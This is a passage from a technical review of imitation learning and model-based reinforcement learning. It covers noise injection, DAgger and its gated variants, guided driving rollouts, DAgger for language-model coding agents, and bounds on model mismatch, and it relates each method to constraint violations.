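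Chunking may also perform well for reasons other than stability. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunked policies with *delayed* ones, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an older observation. Across 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, the delayed policies succeeded at least as often as the chunked ones. The demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier, so part of the benefit comes from matching how people respond. Chunking did reduce compounding error, but acting on old observations often reduced it just as well.

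### Noise injection

The other remedy changes the demonstrations. With *noise injection*, the expert chooses an action, the machine carries it out with a random disturbance added, and the recorder stores the action the expert intended. The expert then has to correct the resulting deviation, so the recordings include examples of recovery.

In the drifting-offset example, suppose the disturbance is anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25 at each step. Under the expert, the offset can then reach almost 0.5 instead of staying within 0.2. The data therefore cover 0.24, where the offset settles under the learner with b = 0.12 if it keeps copying the expert. The expert still doesn't violate the constraint during collection, though it could if the disturbances exceeded 0.5.

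Zhang and colleagues prove that noise injection prevents exponential growth even when the dynamics are open-loop unstable. For a suitable constant noise level, the total squared deviation is at most a constant times T times the squared error on the new demonstrations. A learner's mistakes enter the system through its actions, as the noise does, so the noise spreads the data most in the directions where the dynamics amplify mistakes most. The noise therefore doesn't need to reach every possible state.

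The procedure records the expert's intended actions because a learner trained on the disturbed actions has to fit the noise as well. In HalfCheetah with large disturbances, recording the intended actions improved performance, while recording the disturbed ones was catastrophic. The procedure also leaves some demonstrations undisturbed (half of them, in the theorem). When there are many action coordinates, random disturbances of a given strength almost never cancel out, so disturbed runs can miss the states that the undisturbed expert visits. A learner could then fit every disturbed run perfectly and still be wrong in those states.

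An earlier method, *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), fits the noise to the learner's mistakes. It trains a policy on a first batch of demonstrations and measures how the policy's actions differ from the expert's, including which errors tend to occur together. It then scales this pattern to match a guess at the final policy's total error, injects noise with that pattern into the next batch, and trains again on all the data.

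In four simulated walking and running tasks, DART matched DAgger, which asks the expert to label the states the learner itself reaches. Collecting data with DART was also much less risky. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5%, while the policies DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the expert. Laskey and colleagues also had four people teach a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. With 40 demonstrations per method, DART succeeded in 79% of trials and plain cloning in 49%. Doubling the noise scale lowered DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because people found it harder to demonstrate the task.

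Laskey and colleagues also tried noise of equal strength in every direction and found that it led to unsafe policies, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that such noise works well. The amount of noise may explain the disagreement. Laskey and colleagues gave each action coordinate a standard deviation of 1, so a typical disturbance across Humanoid's 17 coordinates has a total size of about 4. Zhang and colleagues used at most 0.25 on Humanoid and added no noise to half the demonstrations. The two groups also used different experts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

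### Whether the expert has to be asked again

DAgger and DART both alternate between training and collecting data. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary, because a single round of noisy demonstrations, collected before any policy exists, gives a near-optimal guarantee.

Their simulation experiments support the claim. They gave DAgger and DART as many demonstrations as noise injection, split into five rounds, and ran the policies for 300 steps. On HalfCheetah, with noise levels up to 1, strong enough noise did about as well as the two iterative methods. On Humanoid, noise injection was more reliable. DAgger sometimes did worse because its early policies performed poorly, and DART because it shaped the noise too aggressively.

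The theorem assumes that the expert stabilises the system, that the expert, learner and dynamics are smooth, and that the expert's action depends only on the current state. Contact with objects can break the smoothness assumption, and a human expert's action may depend on more than the current state. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) points out that when an expert's actions also depend on an intention, injected noise can hide that intention by changing the recent movements from which a learner could often infer it.

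Noise can also make the expert fail during data collection. Zhang and colleagues chose the highest noise level on Humanoid so that the demonstrations would contain 80% of the possible steps; the rest were lost because the expert fell over. Such falls are acceptable in a simulator, but on a physical machine some of them could themselves be constraint violations.

The guarantee also requires the learner's error on the noisy demonstrations to be small. If the learner is too limited to match the expert, the bound may allow deviations large enough to violate the constraint. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much the learner would gain from more rounds of interaction.

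## Training on the states the learner itself reaches

Noise injection has to guess in advance which states a learner's mistakes will lead to. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, finds them by running the learner. Ross and colleagues introduced it as a loop:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recordings.
2. The current policy performs the task, and a recorder stores the states it reaches.
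3. The expert labels each of these states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The engineer adds the labelled states to the dataset and trains a new policy on everything collected so far.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineer keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also take control at randomly chosen steps. This keeps the first policies, which are the worst, from filling the dataset with states that later policies never reach.

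One round is enough to repair the failing learner in the drifting-offset example. The learner with b = 0.12 runs for 20 steps, and the expert labels each offset it reaches with the correct push. If the retrained learner copies the expert over this wider range with the same bias, its offset settles safely at 0.24. But the run that produced the labels broke the constraint at step 20. Stopping it at step 5, when the offset was 0.254, would have given the same repair without the violation.

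Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. The policy was a linear steering rule, like the one Bagnell describes. Extra laps of human driving again did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger added about one lap of labelled images per round, and the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., a policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further back, so its play never showed how to get free. DAgger's later rounds included the stuck positions, and the policy learned to escape them.

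### Linear growth and recoverability

Let e be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert, now measured on the *learner's* own states. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the learner's expected extra cost over T steps is at most

u × T × e.

We can see why by starting with the expert in control of the whole task and handing the steps to the learner one at a time, beginning with the first. Each handover adds at most u, and only if the learner picks a different action from the expert at that step. The probabilities of disagreement at the T steps add up to T × e.

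The number u is larger when mistakes are harder to recover from. If the expert can always bring a car back to its lane within ten steps, u is at most 10, and with T = 100 and e = 0.001 the bound is 1 expected violation. On the ledge, no expert can undo a fall, so u is about 100 and the bound is 10, which is no better than the quadratic one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, point out that recovery is often impossible in risk-sensitive tasks, where safety constraints matter most.

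The bound is useful only if e is small, and the states on which we measure e change with every retraining. Ross and colleagues handle this with a result from *online learning*, the study of methods that make a series of choices and incur a loss after each one. In round i, the choice is a policy and the loss is its disagreement with the expert on the states it has just visited. *Regret* is the gap between the average loss of these choices and the average loss of the best single policy, picked with hindsight. A *no-regret* method is one whose average regret shrinks to zero as the rounds go on. Choosing the policy that best fits all the data so far has this property if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola. So

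average disagreement of the policies, each on its own states ≤ e* + average regret,

where e* is the disagreement of the best single policy over all the states collected. At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average. After enough rounds, DAgger has therefore produced a policy whose e is close to e*.

For a 1,000-step task with u = 10 and a limit of one expected violation, e must be below 0.0001. The quadratic bound, e × T², would require e to be below 0.000001, a hundred times stricter. However, e* is small only if a single policy can match the expert in every state that earlier policies reached, including the states reached by the worst of them. The theory also assumes a convex loss, but DAgger is often used with neural networks, whose loss is not convex. It also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T, and an unfinished policy is in control during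 each round.

### The last policy may be a bad one

The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last. An average loss of 0.01 over 100 rounds could come from a loss of 1 in the final round and 0 in every earlier round. Practitioners often keep the last policy anyway, because it has learned from the most data and finding the best one requires enough closed-loop data on every candidate.

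In *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, Cheng and Boots (2018) give an example in which a family of methods that includes DAgger produces successively worse policies. A policy outputs the same number x at two successive steps. The first output moves the state from 0 to 10x, and the right action at the second step is to output the state itself, so the cost is (10x − x)², or 81x². The perfect policy is x = 0, but suppose a numerical error makes the first policy output 1. Its run reaches the state 10, so the second policy outputs 10. That run reaches 100, so the third policy outputs 55, the average of the labels 10 and 100, because that is the single number that fits them best. The fourth policy outputs 220, and its cost is about 3.9 million, compared with 81 for the first.

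Whether this happens depends on θ, the ratio of how strongly a change of policy alters the training problem, through the states the policy visits, to how sharply the training loss curves. Cheng and Boots prove that the last policy converges whenever θ is below 1 and can diverge when θ is above 1. In the example, θ is 10.

An engineer can lower the ratio by leaving the expert in control at a fixed share of the steps, but the share needed to guarantee convergence is impractically high. It must exceed (1 − 1/θ) to the power 1/T, which is more than 99% for θ = 2 and a 100-step task. Giving extra weight to the expert's own demonstrations is much more practical. If that weight exceeds θ − 1, the last policy converges, and the error it can reach grows only by a constant factor.

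A policy can also have low regret and still fail in ways that matter for safety. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, describe a car that follows its lane well but is very poor at avoiding collisions. Its average loss may be low because it spends most of its time lane-following. They propose *dynamic regret*, which compares each policy with the best possible policy for the states that the policy being evaluated visits. No method can guarantee low dynamic regret in general, but imitation learning can achieve it if the visited states change only gradually as the policy changes, the condition Cheng and Boots identified.

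### Handing control back before an accident

DAgger's most informative labels come from the mistakes of a partly trained policy. Collecting them is harmless in a video game, but on a real road the policy has to leave its lane before anyone can label what to do there. The labels may also be poor. Zhang and Cho (2016) note in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that people can't drive well without feedback from the car, and a DAgger labeller gets none because their steering doesn't control it.

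Several variants therefore add a *gate*, a rule for when the expert takes over. The expert's actions during these interventions become the new training data.

| Method | What triggers a takeover |
|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | A learned classifier predicts a large steering disagreement with the expert |
| HG-DAgger | A human supervisor judges the situation unsafe |
| EnsembleDAgger | The policy's action is far from the expert's, or several separately trained copies of the policy disagree |
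| ThriftyDAgger | The copies disagree, or a learned estimate of the chance of success is low; the thresholds fit a budget of interventions |

Zhang and Cho tested their method, SafeDAgger, in a car-racing simulator with a rule-based controller as the expert. Their classifier predicts whether the policy's steering differs from the expert's by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. At first it flagged about a fifth of the images. Only flagged images go into the dataset, whereas plain DAgger asks the expert about every state. A policy trained only on demonstrations drove perfectly on three unfamiliar tracks when the expert took over on flagged images. The expert was in control 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% of the time in traffic. These shares fell over the following rounds. After three rounds the policy drove perfectly without the expert taking over, while DAgger improved more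 slowly on the same number of training images.

These results probably make the gate look better than it is, because the expert was a program that could take over instantly, whereas a human driver needs time to look up and react. Zhang and Cho saw a similar trend when they trained a classifier to predict disagreement one second ahead. The gate also measures disagreement about steering rather than danger, so it would pass a car that steers correctly but fails to brake behind a lorry.

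The other triggers have different weaknesses. A human supervisor can recognise dangers that no classifier has learned, but Liu and colleagues consider human gating unreliable because people's behaviour varies so much. Disagreement between copies of a policy indicates that a state is unfamiliar, but an unfamiliar state may be harmless, and copies trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. EnsembleDAgger also compares the policy's action with the expert's at every step, so it can protect the learner during training but not in a deployment without an expert.

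Liu and colleagues derive a trigger from theory instead. In their method, AdapMen, the expert takes over when the learner's action would lower the long-run reward by more than a threshold p, assuming the expert acts from then on. If e is the learner's error rate on the states where the expert stepped in, and those states make up a fraction δ of the steps, the learner's shortfall is at most

p × T + δ × e × T².

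A higher threshold lets more small mistakes through but makes interventions rarer. With T = 100, e = 0.001, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, compared with 10 for behaviour cloning, where the expert is always in control. The bound doesn't need recoverability, but it requires someone to estimate the long-run effect of each action, which may be as hard as the original problem in a new and dangerous situation.

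Gating also leaves the dataset with few states beyond the handover point, because the expert takes over before the learner has gone far off course. This matters little if the gate and the expert are still there at deployment, but without them the learner may drift into states for which it has little training data and no expert to correct it. SafeDAgger inherits DAgger's guarantee only if its designers raise the threshold until the gate never triggers, though Zhang and Cho found this unnecessary in their simulator.

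### Guided rollouts in place of labels

Companies that train driving policies on recorded human driving usually can't ask the drivers what they would have done in other situations. *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) uses the recording as a guide instead. It reconstructs a recorded drive as a three-dimensional scene and lets the policy drive through it. At each step the policy proposes 64 paths, and the simulator follows the one closest to the human driver's over the next two seconds. If that path is more than 3 metres from the human's, the simulator gradually blends it into the human's. The policy then trains on the resulting drive as a new demonstration, so it learns from its own best proposals in states close to those it reaches by itself.

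The starting policy had learned from 20,000 hours of human driving. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues fine-tuned it on three guided 20-second drives in each of 8,251 scenes and tested it in 920 others. The driving score is the average number of kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the marked road).

| Policy | Driving score | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.444 | 5.3% |
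| More training on human recordings | 0.422 | 6.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the human drives, re-rendered in the simulator | 0.499 | 4.6% |
| RoaD | 0.630 | 2.4% |
| RoaD without choosing the closest path | 0.485 | 5.8% |
| RoaD without blending | 0.503 | 5.2% |
| RoaD, second round of fine-tuning | 0.661 | 4.2% |

The re-rendered drives contain the simulator's artificial-looking images but none of the policy's own deviations, so most of RoaD's advantage must come from something other than adapting to those images. Guidance is essential because a policy trained to copy its own unguided drives also copies its mistakes. The second round raised the driving score, mainly because the car left the road less often and drove further, but it also nearly doubled the collision rate, which matters to anyone who must keep collisions under a limit.

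The test leaves out some of the closed-loop shift. Other cars and pedestrians replay their recorded movements whatever the policy does. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues also excluded incidents in which the car had strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded path, because the reconstructed images become unreliable there. This removes the largest deviations, which take a policy furthest from its data. In a separate set of 75 scenes, fine-tuning raised the score less in a simulator that renders scenes by a different method (from 0.33 to 0.58) than in the one used for training (from 0.28 to 0.75), so some of the gain is specific to the training simulator.

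### DAgger for language-model agents

A language model that repairs software also works in a closed loop. It searches files, edits code and runs commands over many turns, and an early wrong edit changes what it reads afterwards. The state is the full history of the session, and an action is one turn. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026, *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*) trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate a 30-billion-parameter teacher on real software issues. At each turn, a random draw determined whether the teacher or the student acted, and the teacher's choice became the training label either way.

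On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues with tests that check each fix, the models solved the following shares of 466 tasks.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitating the teacher's successful sessions | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Distillation on sessions run by the student alone | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Comparing DAgger with plain imitation does not isolate the effect of training on the student's own states, because DAgger also used more data. It collected 512 new sessions in each of five rounds, while plain imitation learned from only 684 successful sessions. A more direct test measured the divergence between the 4B student's choices and the teacher's in sessions run by the student alone. Under plain imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training went on. Under DAgger, it stayed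 near 0.10. We would expect this if more training on the teacher's states stopped helping on the student's.

During training, the teacher's share of turns fell from 100% to 60% and stayed there, although DAgger's original guarantee requires the expert's average share to approach zero. At 60%, the chance that the student acts for ten turns in a row is about 1 in 10,000, so the data contain very few states that follow a long run of the student's own decisions. The teacher's frequent turns explain why early sessions made any progress. With about 3,000 training samples, DAgger solved 20% of a 100-task subset, and distillation on the student's own sessions solved 13%. Li and colleagues measured solved tasks, not harmful actions, so their results don't show whether the method would keep an agent within a constraint.

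### Repairing the compressed robot policy

Two simpler remedies failed to fix the 8-layer robot policy that never got the aubergine into the basket. Jia first continued training it on the original recordings, and it still succeeded in 0 of 24 trials. Adding recordings of the same type of task brought its average gripper and rotation commands closer to those of the 12-layer original, but it again succeeded in 0 of 24 trials.

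The compressed policy also commanded too little upward movement, so Jia tried correcting its output. Adding a constant upward push, at six strengths, never produced more than 1 success in 36. Blocking downward commands once the gripper had started to close gave 0 and 2 successes in 36 at two settings, which is within chance variation of the policy's usual score. Neither correction fixed the policy because the lack of upward movement was a symptom of another problem.

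The fix that worked was to replace half of each training batch with successful runs of the original policy, recorded in the test simulator. On object layouts absent from these runs, the compressed policy then succeeded in 18 of 36 trials and the original in 17. With otherwise identical training that lacked the new data, the compressed policy's success rate stayed at or near zero.

The 324 added runs came from the original policy, not the failing one, so this was not DAgger. They differed from the old data in their states, scene appearance and action consistency, and in including only successful runs. Jia interprets the result as evidence that the training data lacked examples from the states the compressed policy reaches. The experiment can't confirm this. Labelling the failing policy's own states would test it more directly, but that has not yet been done.

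### When the expert sees more than the learner

All these methods assume that the learner could reproduce the expert's action if it had enough examples. In driving simulators, the expert is often a program that reads the exact position of every car and pedestrian, while the learner has only cameras and other sensors. Suppose a pedestrian is hidden behind a van in one of every ten otherwise identical scenes. The expert brakes in that scene and drives on in the other nine. The learner receives the same image each time, so if it is trained on squared error, it brakes at a tenth of the expert's strength in all ten. Labelling more states with DAgger adds more contradictory examples, and e*, the error of the best available policy, stays high.

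Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, measured how much this matters in the driving simulator CARLA. They restricted the expert to road users and traffic lights that the learner's cameras could see. They also made it slow down at night and in heavy rain, brake for visible hazards nearby and leave more room for oncoming traffic when turning. The restricted expert drove about as well as the original. They then trained the same learner on the same amount of data from each expert and scored it by multiplying the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. Switching to the restricted expert's data raised the score from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on routes of about 2 kilometres, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 metres, where there was less room for improvement.

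The experts in DAgger's early successes also had information that the learner lacked. The Mario expert had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future, and SafeDAgger's expert knew the distances to other cars. This mismatch evidently didn't prevent learning in those simpler settings, but it may have limited how closely the learner could match the expert.

Even with better labels, a learner still needs data from the states it reaches itself. Nguyen and colleagues found that their older learner corrected its course using its navigation targets, which are points along the planned route. Whenever it drifted, it steered hard towards the next point, sometimes ignoring traffic or obstacles in between. Changing how the network used these points raised the score further, to 42.1, but the car left its route more often because it no longer steered sharply back. The new learner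 had trained only on driving along the route, with small changes of viewpoint, and it struggled to return after larger deviations. Nguyen and colleagues name DAgger and reinforcement learning as possible remedies.

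## Why a model fitted to old data misleads a new policy

In *model-based reinforcement learning*, an engineer fits a dynamics model to recorded data, and a program called a planner searches for a policy that does well when the model predicts the next states. This requires no expert to copy and fewer trials on the real machine. The planner can also check a constraint in advance by counting predicted violations. But it can choose actions that the recordings never included, and the model's predictions for those actions may be wrong.

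This can happen even when a model fits its data perfectly. Suppose an engineer knows that the machine with the drifting offset follows a rule of the form x′ = ax + bu, and estimates a and b from the expert's demonstrations. The expert always applies u = −0.6x, so the offset halves at every recorded step, and any a and b with a − 0.6b = 0.5 match the data exactly. The true values, a = 1.1 and b = 1, satisfy this equation, but so do a = 0.5 and b = 0. A model with the second pair predicts that the offset shrinks on its own and that pushing does nothing, so a planner that tries to save effort will never push. The model predicts no violations, but on the real machine an offset of 0.2 grows by 10% a step and passes the limit of 1 after 17 steps.

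### The batch procedure and its guarantee

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a procedure they call Batch, which covers many common ways of learning a model:

1. Sample state-action pairs from a fixed *exploration distribution* ν, and record the next state for each.
2. Choose a class of models, and fit the one that best predicts these recordings.
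3. Find a policy with a low cost in this model, and deploy it.

The samples might come from an expert, an existing controller, or placing the machine in randomly chosen states. Each step has a known cost, here between 0 and 1, which is discounted by a factor of γ for each step into the future. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

The guarantee uses these quantities:

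- J(π) is the expected discounted cost of policy π on the real machine.
- π̂ is the learned policy, and π′ is any policy we want to compare it with, such as the best one.
- The *planning gap* is how much more π̂ costs than π′ in the model. It is at most zero if the planner has found the model's best policy.
- ε is the model error. For each state-action pair, we add up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every next state, then average over ν. The result lies between 0 and 2.
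- m(π) is the *mismatch coefficient* of π, the largest ratio between how often π visits a state-action pair and how often ν contains it. Visits are discounted in the same way as costs.
- H = γ/(1 − γ)² is the *horizon factor*, which is 9,900 for γ = 0.99.

Ross and Bagnell's Theorem 3.1 then states that

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + planning gap + ½ × (m(π̂) + m(π′)) × H × ε.

The proof first bounds the gap between the predicted and real costs of a single policy π. If the model's error is 0.001 at every step, the model puts half of that, 0.0005, of the probability on the wrong next states each time. A wrong next state can change the discounted cost of all later steps by at most γ/(1 − γ), or 99. The discount weights of all the steps add up to 100, so the predicted cost is off by at most 100 × 99 × 0.0005. In general, the bound is ½ × H times the model error averaged over the states and actions that π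 itself visits. *ARMOR* (2022), which uses a learned model to improve existing policies, gives nearly the same bound under its usual name, the *simulation lemma*.

The data only provide the error averaged over ν, but π can visit any pair at most m(π) times as often as ν contains it. So

|predicted cost of π − J(π)| ≤ ½ × m(π) × H × ε.

The theorem follows by applying this to both π̂ and π′ and adding the planning gap between them. Ross and Bagnell also construct examples in which the theorem holds with equality, so improving it requires further assumptions.

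An engineer can't measure ε directly, because the recordings contain next states, not their probabilities. Minimising logarithmic loss controls ε indirectly, since ε is at most the square root of twice the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds that of the true dynamics. To guarantee an ε of 0.001 this way, the excess must be no more than 0.0000005. For a continuous system without noise, the measure is too strict to be useful, because a model that predicts a position even slightly wrong gets the maximum error of 2. The guarantees for imitation similarly count a tiny steering difference as a complete error.

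### Why planning makes the mismatch worse

The comparison policy's coefficient, m(π′), is unavoidable, because we can't expect to match π′ if it spends most of its time in states that the data rarely cover. An engineer can keep m(π′) small by collecting data from states that good policies are likely to visit, for example by recording an expert.

The learned policy's coefficient, m(π̂), is more damaging because the planner chooses π̂ after the data are collected, using the model's predictions. Ross and Bagnell point out that the model may greatly underestimate costs where data are scarce, which leads the planner to choose a policy that goes there. The model may overestimate costs elsewhere, but the planner avoids those regions, so the two kinds of error don't cancel out.

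A model whose errors average to zero can still mislead a planner that picks the policy with the fewest predicted violations. Suppose 100 candidate policies would each cause 10 violations, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 4. The lowest of the 100 predictions will typically be about 0, but the policy the planner picks will still cause 10 violations.

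A uniform exploration distribution is often the best choice for Batch to protect against every policy the planner might choose. But with 1,000 states and 10 actions, the coefficient can then be as high as 10,000. Uniform sampling also usually requires the ability to place the machine in any state. If the engineer can only run an existing controller from the usual starting states, m(π̂) has no upper limit, and the new policy can be arbitrarily worse than the controller it replaces.

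More data from the same distribution reduces the error from a finite sample, but not the error that remains when no model in the class matches the real system, such as when a linear model describes a nonlinear machine. In the theorem, the same coefficients multiply that remaining error.

Choosing the model with the lowest average error can be a mistake. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem in which only the action at one state, A, matters much, because it determines whether the system goes on to a high-cost state. A model that is wrong only at A has a lower prediction error than one that is correct only at A, but it leads the planner to the wrong decision. Vemula and colleagues therefore fit models by how much an error changes the predicted future cost.

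### What the bound means for a constraint

The single-policy bound applies directly to constraints if the cost is 1 for each violating step and 0 otherwise. A policy that visits states and actions exactly as often as they appear in the data has a coefficient of 1. With γ = 0.99 and a model error of 0.001, its predicted number of discounted violations is off by at most about 5. If the coefficient is 20, the prediction can be off by 99 out of a possible 100.

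The larger figure can be reached. For example, a machine might have a quick start and a slow start. The quick start always jams it, and every step spent jammed is a violation. A tenth of the engineers' samples show the jammed machine, but only 1 in 2,000 shows a quick start. The model predicts everything correctly except that it predicts the quick start will work. Its average error is 2/2,000 = 0.001.

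A planner designed to save time will choose the quick start because the model predicts 0 violations, but the real machine produces 99. With γ = 0.99, the first step makes up 1% of the policy's discounted visits, 20 times the share of quick starts in the data.

An error spread evenly over all states does less harm. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that if the model error is at most ε in every state, the predicted cost is off by at most

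1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

For γ = 0.99, this gives 4.7 when ε = 0.001 and about 50 when ε = 0.02. The older formula gives 99 for ε = 0.02 because it adds new errors even after the model and the real system have diverged. But Lobel and Parr's result requires a limit on the error in every state, including those with little data. An average error of 0.02 over the policy's visits isn't enough, since the quick start has that average and still reaches 99.

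An engineer could allow for model error by planning with a stricter budget. If the real budget is 10 discounted violations and the coefficient is 1, allowing at most 5 predicted violations is enough. If the coefficient is 20, even a policy with zero predicted violations may exceed the real budget. The engineer usually can't tell these cases apart beforehand, because m(π̂) depends on which states the policy visits on the real machine.

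Data without any violations don't solve this, because the bound then gives no limit on the model's mistake for a policy that violates the constraint. The definition of the coefficient implies that a policy's share of violating steps is at most m(π) times the share in the data. If the share in the data is zero, a policy with a finite coefficient never violates the constraint, whatever the model predicts, so any policy that does violate it has an infinite coefficient.

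### Collecting data from the current policy

The alternative that Ross and Bagnell propose extends DAgger from imitation to model fitting. The real machine takes over the expert's role, because it supplies the correct answer (the next state) whenever the policy runs. From an initial model, the procedure repeats these steps:

1. Find a good policy in the current model.
2. Collect new transitions on the real machine, half from the exploration distribution ν and half by running the current policy.
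3. Add them to all the earlier data and fit a new model.

In the version they analyse, each run of the policy stops with probability 1 − γ at every step, and only its last transition enters the dataset. The samples therefore follow the policy's discounted visit distribution, but with γ = 0.99, recording one transition takes about 100 real steps on average.

After enough rounds, Theorem 4.1 guarantees that the best policy in the sequence satisfies

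J(best policy) ≤ J(π′) + average planning gap + m(π′) × H × (ε* + average regret),

where ε* is the average error of the best single model on all the data collected. As in DAgger, a no-regret fitting method makes the average regret vanish. The same bound holds for a policy that picks one member of the sequence at random at the start of each run. It holds for the last policy only if the visited states settle down as the rounds go on.

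The learned policy's coefficient has disappeared because half of the new data come from that policy. Its predicted cost is off by at most ½ × H times the model's error on the policy's own visits. For π′, the limit is ½ × H × m(π′) times the model's error on the exploration data. Since m(π′) is at least 1, the two limits add up to at most m(π′) × H times the average of the two errors, which is the model's error on the half-and-half data.

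With γ = 0.99, a model error of 0.001 and m(π′) = 2, the error term is 19.8. Under Batch, for a learned policy with a coefficient of 20, the term would be 108.9, which is more than the largest possible cost. This comparison assumes a model error of 0.001 in both cases, which is harder to achieve with the iterated procedure because one model has to fit the states from every round, as the policy does in DAgger. If no model in the class can do so, the error on the collected data stays high and the engineer can see that the class is inadequate, whereas Batch can have a low training error and still produce a bad policy.

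The half-and-half sampling also limits the gap between predicted and actual constraint violations for the policies in the sequence. Averaged over the rounds, this gap is at most H times the average model error, or 9.9 in the example, whatever ν covers. But an average of 9.9 over 100 rounds could still include ten rounds in which the model predicts no violations and the machine violates the constraint at every step after the first.

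The opening example shows why the exploration data have to stay. The planner's policy never pushes, so running it for even two or three steps shows that an offset grows by 10% without a push, which means a = 1.1. Together with the expert's recordings, this gives b = 1, and the next model is correct. The engineer can stop the run long before the offset reaches 1. If the engineer threw away the expert's recordings, the new data would contain no pushes and would not determine b.

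If a model can't fit all its data and exploration samples make up only a small part of it, the fitted model can be inaccurate on those samples in exchange for lower error on the learned policies' data. The model may then be wrong about the states that a better policy would visit, and the planner may never reach those states and expose the error. Ross and Bagnell keep the two sources in equal balance to prevent this. MBPO, a widely used later algorithm, also alternates between fitting a model and improving a policy, but trains the policy on short synthetic rollouts.

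### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested both procedures on a simulated helicopter with 21 state coordinates and 4 controls. The simulator is nonlinear and the learned models were linear, so none of them could match it exactly. The tasks were to hover and to fly a "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis with its nose pointing inward. Random forces and torques disturbed the helicopter throughout.

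They tried three exploration distributions. The first consisted of states and actions close to the desired path, with a little random noise. The second came from an expert controller they had computed from a linear approximation of the true dynamics, and the third came from the same expert with noise added to its controls.

For hovering, every method collected 100 transitions per round. The standard version ran for 50 rounds and a harder one for 100. In the harder version, the controls took effect one step late and the models could not represent the delay. The iterated procedure clearly outperformed Batch with all three exploration distributions and reached a good policy sooner. Batch did well with only one of the three in each version. The iterated procedure eventually outperformed the expert too. Noise and delay pushed the helicopter into states far from hover, where the expert's linear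 approximation was poor, while the learned model had data from the states its own policies visited.

The funnel task required four full circles. There were 100 rounds of 500 transitions each, and every time step had its own linear model. The iterated procedure again did well with all three distributions, but Batch didn't.

Ross and Bagnell also ran an earlier method by Abbeel and Ng, which uses expert data only in the first round and data from the learned policies afterwards. The method improved on its initial policy and then stalled in the hovering task, and it improved only slightly in the funnel task. They attribute this to the lack of further expert data, which supports their case for a constant share of exploration.

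The results are averages over 20 repetitions, so they are unlikely to be luck. But the experiments measured total cost, which doesn't show how often the helicopter entered a dangerous state. During data collection for hovering, the experimenters stopped any run that strayed too far from the hover state. A real helicopter would have had to recover from that position.

### What control engineers already knew

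Control engineers were alternating between modelling and controller design well before 2012. They call fitting a dynamics model *system identification*. In a 1991 lecture, Michel Gevers noted that when identification takes place in closed loop, the controller affects the model and its errors, so designing the model and controller separately may not give the most robust result. *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design* (Gevers, 2001) surveys the research that followed.

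Much of it concerned simple models of complicated industrial plants, and such models are bound to be wrong somewhere. A very inaccurate model can still produce an excellent controller if it is accurate about the features that matter for control. For instance, its prediction of the plant's eventual response to a constant input can be badly wrong, as long as the model is accurate around the fastest changes the new controller must handle.

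For a simple type of controller design, Gevers shows that the gap between the loop's actual and intended behaviour equals the model's filtered prediction error on data from the actual loop. Standard fitting methods can't minimise this error, because changing the model changes the controller, which in turn changes the data. Engineers therefore fit each model to data collected under the previous controller, design a new controller, and repeat.

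The first few rounds usually brought large improvements, and later ones brought very little. If engineers kept going, the process sometimes diverged. In 1995, Hjalmarsson and others explained why by showing that such schemes don't generally converge to the best controller that the model class can produce. This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's guarantee, which allows a remaining loss from model error and covers the best policy in the sequence. Their procedure also keeps all earlier data, whereas the schemes Gevers describes fit each model to data from the latest controller.

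One response was to change the controller cautiously from one version to the next. A small change should keep the new controller close to the states in the latest data, and so limit the mismatch that affects the next model. Another was to drop the model and use experiments on the running plant to estimate how to adjust the controller's settings. The chemical company Solvay used this method, called *iterative feedback tuning*, on several of its control loops. The variance fell by 25% to 87%, typically after two to six rounds.

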